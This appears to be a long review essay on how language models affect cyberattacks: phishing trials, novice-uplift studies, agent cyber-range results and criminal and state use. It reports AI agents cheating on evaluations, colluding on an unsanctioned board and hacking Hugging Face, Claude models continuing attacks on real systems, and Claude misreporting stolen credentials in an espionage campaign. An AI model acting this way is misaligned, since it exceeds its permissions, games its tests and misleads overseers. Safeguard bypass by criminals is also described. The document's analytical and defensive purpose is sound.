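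Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger and better controlled comparison in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's own organization, usually one that the attacker has taken over. The researchers worked with a large public university's security team, which sent test emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails on three subjects from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's drafts so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization.

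| Subject | Clicked: human | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Coming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email. The paper marks the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but the test value of 1.84 is below the 1.96 that the usual two-sided test requires. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 wrote about as well as a professional.

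The topic of the message mattered far more than whether a person or a language model wrote it. The supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer. In a survey, 34 people who had entered data rated the internal email address as the strongest reason for trusting the message, at an average of 4.77 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for urgency. A language model can imitate how a supervisor writes, but the attacker still has to get control of an internal account.

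Elsewhere the results are mixed. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists one study in which human-written emails worked better, and another in which model-written emails were more persuasive and readers were bad at telling whether a person or a model had written them.

### A small trial of automatic tailoring

Neither trial had a model research each recipient. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, by several of the same researchers, that did. Their system, which mainly used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up each person online and wrote them an individual email. The 101 participants were again volunteers from universities who expected marketing emails.

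The table shows the number of clicks implied by the published rates. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each result.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
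| Automated, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The automated emails beat the control email by 42 percentage points, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. The comparison with the experts' emails is much less certain. With groups this small, the automated emails could be anywhere from 28 points worse to 27 points better. The researchers concluded that the two performed on par, but their trial would probably have missed even a substantial difference. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would have required nearly 400 people per group.

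The study also compared two different tasks. The experts wrote one email about a research project broad enough to interest their whole group, while the model tailored every message to its recipient.

A formatting mistake also makes the experts' 54% click rate harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered a large block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The mistake may have made the link more noticeable, or the difference may be due to chance.

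The control email also differed from ordinary spam, because email programs blocked some early versions and the researchers toned down the text until it got through. They had expected fewer than 5% of people to click.

The participants stated their university and field when they signed up, which made the system's research on them easier. The researchers themselves rated 88% of its profiles as accurate and sufficient, and 4% as describing the wrong person. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the wording of 48% of the emails, but three quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

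The rise from 30–44% in the earlier trial to 54% in this one does not measure progress in the models, because the later emails were more personal, made a different offer and went to other people.

### The largest trial

The best evidence on tailoring comes from Czybik and colleagues, who ran a trial with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular phishing training. Employees knew that an exercise was coming but not exactly when, and all the emails came from outside addresses.

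About half the employees, 4,010 people, had public information online that the researchers could link to their email addresses. Of these, 3,310 got an email that open-weight models had tailored to them. Another 100, chosen at random, got an email tailored by a senior researcher, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails, a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

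| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper reports click rates of 10.0% for the emails tailored by models and 3.7% and 4.1% for the generic ones. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered, but this mismatch makes little difference to the conclusion. The click rate for the tailored emails was 2.6 times the rate for the two generic emails combined when both are measured per email delivered, and 3.0 times when both are measured per email sent. The second ratio is higher partly because more of the generic emails went to addresses that no longer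 worked.

The paper also gives a factor of 2.74, which matches the ratio for all the tailored emails, including the 100 that a person wrote. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4. That fits a comparison with the human-written generic email alone.

### Were the groups comparable?

Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, but about 85% of those who got a generic one had none. The two groups may differ in ways that affect clicking. For example, staff with a page on the university's website may use their email more.

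The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The results, reported in an appendix, allow a fairer comparison. Of the 547 people who received an email, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without public information. The emails tailored by models drew 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic emails sent to this matched group, rather than 2.6 to 3.0 times as many. Because only 32 people in the matched group clicked, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. Compared with only the generic email that a model wrote, the tailored emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks, a difference that chance could explain.

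The emails also differed in subject. Most of the tailored ones concerned academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones concerned a password and a survey. Choosing a subject that suits the recipient is part of tailoring, so some of the subject's effect can be attributed to the models. But in Bethany's trial the subject alone changed the click rate by a factor of 4.6, and two generic emails can't represent all generic phishing. The password-reset notice also resembled emails from the university's earlier training, which may have made it easy to recognize. A better generic email might have narrowed the gap considerably.

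BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the trial used simple models on people who had been trained and warned. The argument about the models is convincing. The open-weight models that processed the information and wrote the tailored emails had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test. But a warning probably reduces clicks on every kind of email, so without it both click rates might rise while the ratio stayed the same.

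The emails tailored by hand had 2.3 times the click rate of the models' emails, counting only those delivered. Only 99 of the hand-tailored emails arrived, so their true click rate could be between 17% and 34%, which is well above the models' rate. One specialist in phishing research wrote them all, so they show what a skilled attacker can do in seven minutes rather than what a typical criminal would manage. The gap also shows how much room better models had to improve. None of these trials used the far more capable models of late 2026.

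### Why more information did not help

In the Braunschweig trial, tailoring worked worst on people with a lot of public information, though it ought to work best on them. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. The table also includes the matched recipients of generic emails from each group.

| Profile | Clicked on tailored email | Clicked on generic email |
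|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Tailoring the emails made almost no difference for people with long profiles. These people clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have been more careful in general.

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly. A model given only a few facts tended to put them directly into the email, but when given many it paraphrased more and drifted from the subject, so the email felt less personal. The measurements support this only modestly. A typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the words in the profile, compared with 18% for the other groups. Such a small difference hardly explains a click rate half as high, and the share would tend to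 fall anyway as profiles got longer.

Another possible reason is that well-known academics get many invitations from strangers and may have learned to ignore them. A long profile may also contain more mistakes, since the models sometimes confused people with similar names.

A survey supports the idea that mistakes matter. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs, had GPT-4o use these to write phishing emails, and showed each person the emails meant for them. The participants, who knew that the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

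The emails were written at four levels of detail. The model was given only the person's workplace at the lowest level, and at the highest also their name, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project. With more detail, the average rating rose from 56.6 to 64.3, and the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in this share.

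Participants' explanations show why the gain was so small. Accurate details about their daily work made an email more believable, but wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. One person was told to bring lesson plans, which they never used. Participants were also suspicious of emailed requests that they would normally have expected by phone or chat. Here the recipients had supplied the facts themselves, whereas an attacker who collects facts from the web will get more of them wrong.

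Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, also asked people to judge emails instead of trying to phish them. Emails that models had tailored using public social media posts seemed less suspicious to participants than real phishing emails from an industry database. The tailored emails were both written by a model and more personal than ordinary phishing, so this comparison can't show whether a model tailors emails better than a person does.

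Ratings help explain why an email works, but they are a poor measure of how many people it would fool. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people said they would click in 37% of cases, more than three times the click rate for tailored emails in Braunschweig. People evaluating an email for a survey read it differently from people clearing an inbox, and they risk nothing by saying they would click.

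### When a less persuasive message is worth sending

A language model may still be useful to an attacker even if a person's emails work more than twice as well, because the model writes much faster. In the Braunschweig trial, writing 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes and brought 24 clicks. The automated system needed about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor. In the same time, it could have produced about 930 emails, which would bring about 93 clicks at its click rate in the trial.

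Money matters more than time because an attacker can rent more processors. Producing 4,010 tailored emails with a model cost about $120, or $0.03 per email and about $0.30 per click. A person's seven minutes of work on each email would cost $4.03 at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage in January 2024, or about $17 per click. At $2.25 an hour, which the later trial by Heiding and colleagues uses as a global average, each click would cost about $1.08. Tailoring by model is cheaper at both wages, but the advantage is much smaller where wages are low.

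Generic phishing is cheaper still. At the $0.002 per message that Cisco assumed in 2011, sending a generic email to 1,000 people about whom public information exists would cost $2 and bring about 59 clicks at the matched rate. Tailoring all 1,000 emails would cost another $30 and bring about 45 more clicks, at roughly 67 cents per extra click. Tailoring makes sense if a click is worth more than that to the attacker, or if the attacker has a fixed list of targets, such as the staff of one company, and can't write to more people instead.

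The value of a click to an attacker is largely guesswork. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is the median rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. That makes a click worth about $3.20. They also estimated that building a system like theirs would cost $16,120 in labor. With a 54% click rate and labor at $2.25 an hour, an attacker would have to target 9,878 people to recover that cost.

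This estimate depends heavily on the click rate, which came from a small group of student and academic volunteers. If only 10% of people click, as in Braunschweig, the attacker makes about 23 cents per email instead of $1.63 and has to target nearly 70,000 people. Heiding and colleagues' claim that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable also calls for caution, because their model leaves out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money, which earlier research on cybercrime identified as a major obstacle.

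### Would mail filters stop these messages?

The field trials measured how people respond, so the researchers made sure the emails arrived. In Bethany's trial, the test emails bypassed the university's filters to imitate a compromised internal account. In Braunschweig, the university set its spam filter to accept everything from the trial's server. The later trial by Heiding and colleagues had no such exemption, but the researchers dropped control emails that filters had blocked in early tests. The published click rates therefore apply to emails that have already got past the filters.

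Czybik and colleagues also tested the university's commercial spam filter and its threat-detection system on their emails. Together, the two systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The researchers explain that the filter had little to flag because both the human-written and the model-written emails closely resembled ordinary correspondence.

The result shows that checking the wording isn't enough, but filters may still be useful because they also check who sent a message and where its links lead. The links in this test led to a harmless training page. The researchers point out that the university could have blocked the emails by sender name once it recognized the campaign. They give no detection rate for ordinary phishing, so their test can't show whether models made the emails harder to detect. For comparison, automatic defenses at the university in Bethany's trial detected 18,693 phishing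 attempts in 60 days and missed 934 others, but those were real attacks, which the defenses could also detect by their senders and links.

Language models might be better than conventional filters at detecting phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to rate how suspicious emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the model-written emails from their trial, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude also caught about 97% of a larger set of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

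But the researchers tested only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. If 1% of incoming emails are phishing, roughly the share the researchers cite, a filter with that rate would flag about 15 legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught. Employees would soon ignore it. A much larger test on ordinary mail could rule out a false-alarm rate this high.

### From a click to a loss

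In a real attack, a click may do little harm if the victim then becomes suspicious. Of the 1,052 people who clicked in Bethany and colleagues' study, 463 (44%) went on to enter data on the fake page. The share was about half for the supervisor's request but only 23% for the job offer. Two emails with the same click rate could therefore collect very different numbers of passwords.

Even with a stolen password, an attacker may not get in, because many organizations require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Many also limit what each account can reach. None of the trials tested whether an attacker could have used the passwords, taken over an account or moved any money. In an earlier real attack on the university in Bethany's trial, criminals compromised seven accounts, apparently to divert payments overseas. Dealing with it took more than 2,000 hours of staff time and cost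 an estimated $73,500. Nobody has shown that tailoring by a model makes such losses more common.

Average click rates can also mislead an organization about its risk, because an attacker may need only one employee to make a mistake. If each person clicked independently, at the rates found in Braunschweig for people with public information, the chance of at least one click in an office of 20 people would be 70% with a generic email and 89% with tailored ones. In an organization of 100, it would exceed 99% with either.

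An employee who reports a phishing email instead of just deleting it can protect colleagues too, since a single report can alert the security team. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the share of people not intending to click who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%.

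## Does AI help unskilled people break into computer systems?

A stolen password often gives an attacker access to only one employee's account. Getting further takes technical skill that many would-be criminals lack. When researchers gave people chatbots from 2025, nearly all the participants still failed at the harder practice attacks. By April 2026, AI agents could complete the same exercises with almost no human help.

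### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomized trial from RAND, an American research organization, to find out how much these models help attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not.

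The challenges formed three attack chains, each a practice attack divided into a series of questions. Access to AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could explain them.

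AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation that led them to carry on with the rest of the attack.

Help with the first step of an attack does little to raise the chance of completing it if the later steps stay hard. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each one. The novice will complete the attack about 8% of the time. If a chatbot raises the chance at the first step to 90%, the novice will complete it only about 12% of the time.

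Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison is also weaker because it leaves out everyone who failed. For example, if AI enabled some slower novices to finish, the finishers with AI were a less skilled group than those without it, and the true time saving was larger.

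Refusals reduced the help participants got. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people gained from models with safeguards on. A criminal with an equally good model that never refused might gain more.

### What could a trial of this size detect?

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose half of RAND's participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 58% of those with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 40% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about –4 to 40 percentage points. A trial with groups of that size would fail to detect a true gain of 18 points nearly two times in three.

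RAND would have needed about 235 novices to detect an 18-point gain four times out of five, well above the number of people in the entire trial. Detecting a 5-point gain, like the one among technical participants, would have required about 3,000 people. The trial also couldn't establish that novices gained more than technical participants, because with groups this small, the 13-point difference between their gains has a margin of error of about 31 points.

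The harder chains are more informative. If, say, two of 78 people with AI had completed one of them, the true success rate would be unlikely to exceed 9%. So the trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable a large share of people to carry out a difficult attack in the time allowed. It can't rule out a success rate of 1 or 2%, which would matter if many thousands of people tried.

### Getting one step further

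A trial can detect smaller gains if it measures how far people get instead of only whether they finish. Che, Poveda and colleagues measured progress this way in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on programs written by others. The researchers developed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, and 38 novices made 101 attempts at them, some with code from mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet.

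People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

Che and colleagues then combined the results of the eight tasks. They estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant. They attribute this to having only eight tasks, which is reasonable, but the finding is still fairly fragile.

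Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker ones gained the most. Those below the 60th percentile closed, on average, 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly once often do better the next time anyway, but the result agrees with RAND's larger estimate for novices. Both studies suggest that the models of 2025 helped beginners make progress but did not enable most of them to complete a difficult attack.

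### The same challenges, given to agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, so the researchers had reason to revise their earlier view. They had put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

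| | RAND's trial | RAND's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Leading models of 2025, used as chatbots | Models available in April 2026, used as agents |
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | The agents, with minimal human oversight |
| Time | Eight hours allowed | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |
| What the study measured | How much AI helped a person | What agents could do almost alone |

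The two results are compatible because the human's role changed. Someone using a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the answer, act on it and notice when something has gone wrong. A novice can fail at any of these steps even if the chatbot's advice is good. An agent reads the results of its actions and decides what to do next, so the novice's lack of skill holds it back much less. The models had also improved. RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, so its comparison can't show which change mattered more.

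No novices took part in the follow-up. The claim that novices can now carry out such attacks is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. It is plausible, since Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone who can install the agent could have got the same result, and that chatbots can help people install it. But a trial that gave agents to novices would test the claim directly.

The cost and time figures also need a small correction because not every result came from a fresh start. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues warn defenders that an incompletely repaired system may be cheaper to attack again.

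A more important limitation is that nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it. The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the attacker proves they got in by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that agents may soon solve all such exercises, and that future tests need active defenders. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which these exercises don't measure.

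### Does the attacker's own skill still matter?

People still made a considerable difference on a larger network with a different model. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair could use an agent running a 2026 model from DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network.

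Participants with the agent reported 15.3 valid security findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. An effect that large can be detected even with 20 people per group, whereas RAND could have missed a gain of 18 points even though its trial was much bigger.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself. It produced 22 findings, more than the average participant in either group, but never got into the internal network. Another run might have gone better. The participant with the best score in the study worked without AI. The participants weren't novices, so the results don't show whether a beginner would have known how to redirect the agent when it got stuck.

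Some evidence suggests that AI may not help beginners break into computer systems. The training company Hack The Box analyzed 1,078 teams in a three-day hacking competition, including 120 that used AI agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams did better with the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so the beginners who used them may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

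This appears to contradict the finding that weaker participants gained the most. One explanation is that skill matters most when an agent can do much but not all of a task, because someone has to notice its mistakes. Skill matters less when the agent can do the whole task, as in RAND's follow-up. If so, novices will be able to carry out more attacks without an expert as agents improve.

### Tests on harder networks

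AISI measures this improvement by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times. Newer models have exceeded the faster projection.

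AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network's designers had deliberately left a way in.

They left none for Zero Energy, a harder range that took five months to build. Two OpenAI models still broke in without human help on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

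| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The time of 5 hours and 18 minutes and the cost of $50 reported in headlines are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. Neither point changes the main result that models went from completing an easy range to completing a much harder one in less than eight months.

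Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The Zero Energy network had automated security controls but no security team to respond, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test didn't measure whether the models could gain that foothold themselves, for example by phishing. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum, because a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

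The lack of defenders matters particularly because models may be weak at hiding from them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened too, so evaluators evidently use different standards for "hardened".

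OpenAI's top cybersecurity risk level, "Critical", applies to a model that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also applies to a model that can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This second criterion is especially relevant to novices, because stating a goal takes very little skill. AISI says its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

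### When agents entered real systems

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was more cautious about what agents could do. According to TechInformed, it said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The report also said that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

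This was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time, but the results on AISI's ranges have made its judgment about reliability out of date. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents under test had broken into real systems outside their companies.

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the evaluation's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

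OpenAI did not direct the attack and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), did not know it was happening. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype the company never intended to release. An ordinary criminal would have had neither that model nor the computing power to run so many agents.

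Anthropic's cases involved fewer agents. In each, a single Claude model worked alone, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards included in its released models, as is usual in such tests.

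Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that test. The company found no attempt to hide what had happened.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, the month before the *International AI Safety Report* came out, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. The experts were right that nobody had reported an autonomous attack, but an agent had already broken into real systems during a test. A lack of reports is weak evidence that no intrusion has happened, because even the company running the agent can overlook one for seven months.

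None of these incidents involved a criminal using a model to attack someone. They show that agents can carry out long attacks on real systems without a person directing each step, which tests on simulated networks alone could not show. They don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, but most of those runs were not attacks and had no way to reach the internet, so the four incidents can't be divided by that total to get a success rate.

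In one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. As for criminal use, Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut* mentions a purported agent-run ransomware attack in July 2026.

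### Which models can a novice get?

The public gets a different version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the one that broke into Zero Energy. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI offers broader cybersecurity help only to approved users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to defeat its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a determined attacker may behave differently, but refusals had already slowed people down in RAND's trial with weaker models.

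Refusals offer much less protection with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that restrictions at the big AI companies won't work in the long term. He expects people to share small models without guardrails, as unskilled hackers already share attack tools.

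Schneier also writes that such models, especially in groups, are just as good as the leading companies' models. AISI's measurements don't support that for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest range (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

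A lag of a few months still gives defenders some warning. RAND advises companies to keep patching known flaws and to prepare for attackers who, with AI's help, continue past the point where they would once have given up. Patching is more urgent, because Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

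## What have real attackers been seen doing with language models?

In 2023, much of the evidence that criminals used language models consisted of advertisements. By late 2026, investigators were recovering the working files of attackers who had let AI agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion. Most of this record comes from companies that sell language models or protection against attacks. It is much better evidence of attackers using the models than of how much more damage they do as a result.

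### Chatbots sold to criminals

Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in March 2023 that ChatGPT could help criminals write convincing phishing messages and help people with little technical knowledge produce malicious code. Like the taxonomies, the warning was mainly a forecast.

That July, sellers on criminal forums began to advertise WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots supposedly built for crime. WormGPT did exist, and was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. A researcher for the security company SlashNext used it to write a persuasive email asking an account manager to pay a fake invoice. Its developer closed it in August, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him. There was less evidence for FraudGPT, which cost $200 a month. The security company Trend Micro found no solid proof that it worked, and suspected that some rival services just passed their customers'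 requests on to ChatGPT.

The market still grew, and by November 2025 its sellers were operating like ordinary software companies, with advertising in free versions and subscriptions for extra features, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Sellers of almost every notable tool promised help with phishing. Some products still weren't what their sellers claimed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that Xanthorox's sellers presented it as an independent model, but it ran on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. The developers of those models could therefore still cut off its access.

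Criminals disagree about the value of these tools. The security company Sophos monitors their forums, and its *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes people selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also describes a recruiter who had hired call-center staff for phishing and now wanted someone skilled at instructing AI models. Sellers also offered voice bots for telephone fraud, which had favorable reviews. Others on the forums dismissed AI or worried that it would take work from malware writers. These worries may be better evidence that the tools are useful than the reviews are, because people who fear losing work don't profit from saying so.

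### Ordinary tasks for state-linked groups

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on state-linked users. They named five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, correct code and draft text they could use for phishing. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that the models gave them only limited help beyond what existing tools offered. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the models.

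Two years later, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that most malicious use still centered on producing text, code or media, including phishing messages, translations and summaries of stolen data.

By then, Google could sometimes connect what a group asked Gemini, Google's model, with what the group did next. One group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona the target might respond to. A North Korean group that poses as recruiters used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at defense companies.

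Attackers have used models for research, tailoring and pretexting, the steps that the early papers expected models to make easier. But Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups in late 2025. These groups already employed people who could research a target and write a letter, so the models probably saved them time more than they enabled new kinds of attack.

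### The espionage campaign against 30 organizations

In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more ambitious use, an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

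Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, such as approving the move from looking for weaknesses to using them. If Anthropic's estimate refers to working time, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations with Claude as without it.

The estimate doesn't measure how good the work was. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check what it reported. *The agentic shift*, an analysis by the risk consultancy Control Risks, mentions these errors but still concludes that a commercial model can now do most of the labor of an operation that once took a well-resourced team.

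Some outside specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other companies could not look for the same group or check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted this omission and thought existing defenses would probably detect the widely available tools the group had used. Others wondered why the attackers had gotten so much more out of Claude than legitimate users did. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are capable and that it monitors them closely.

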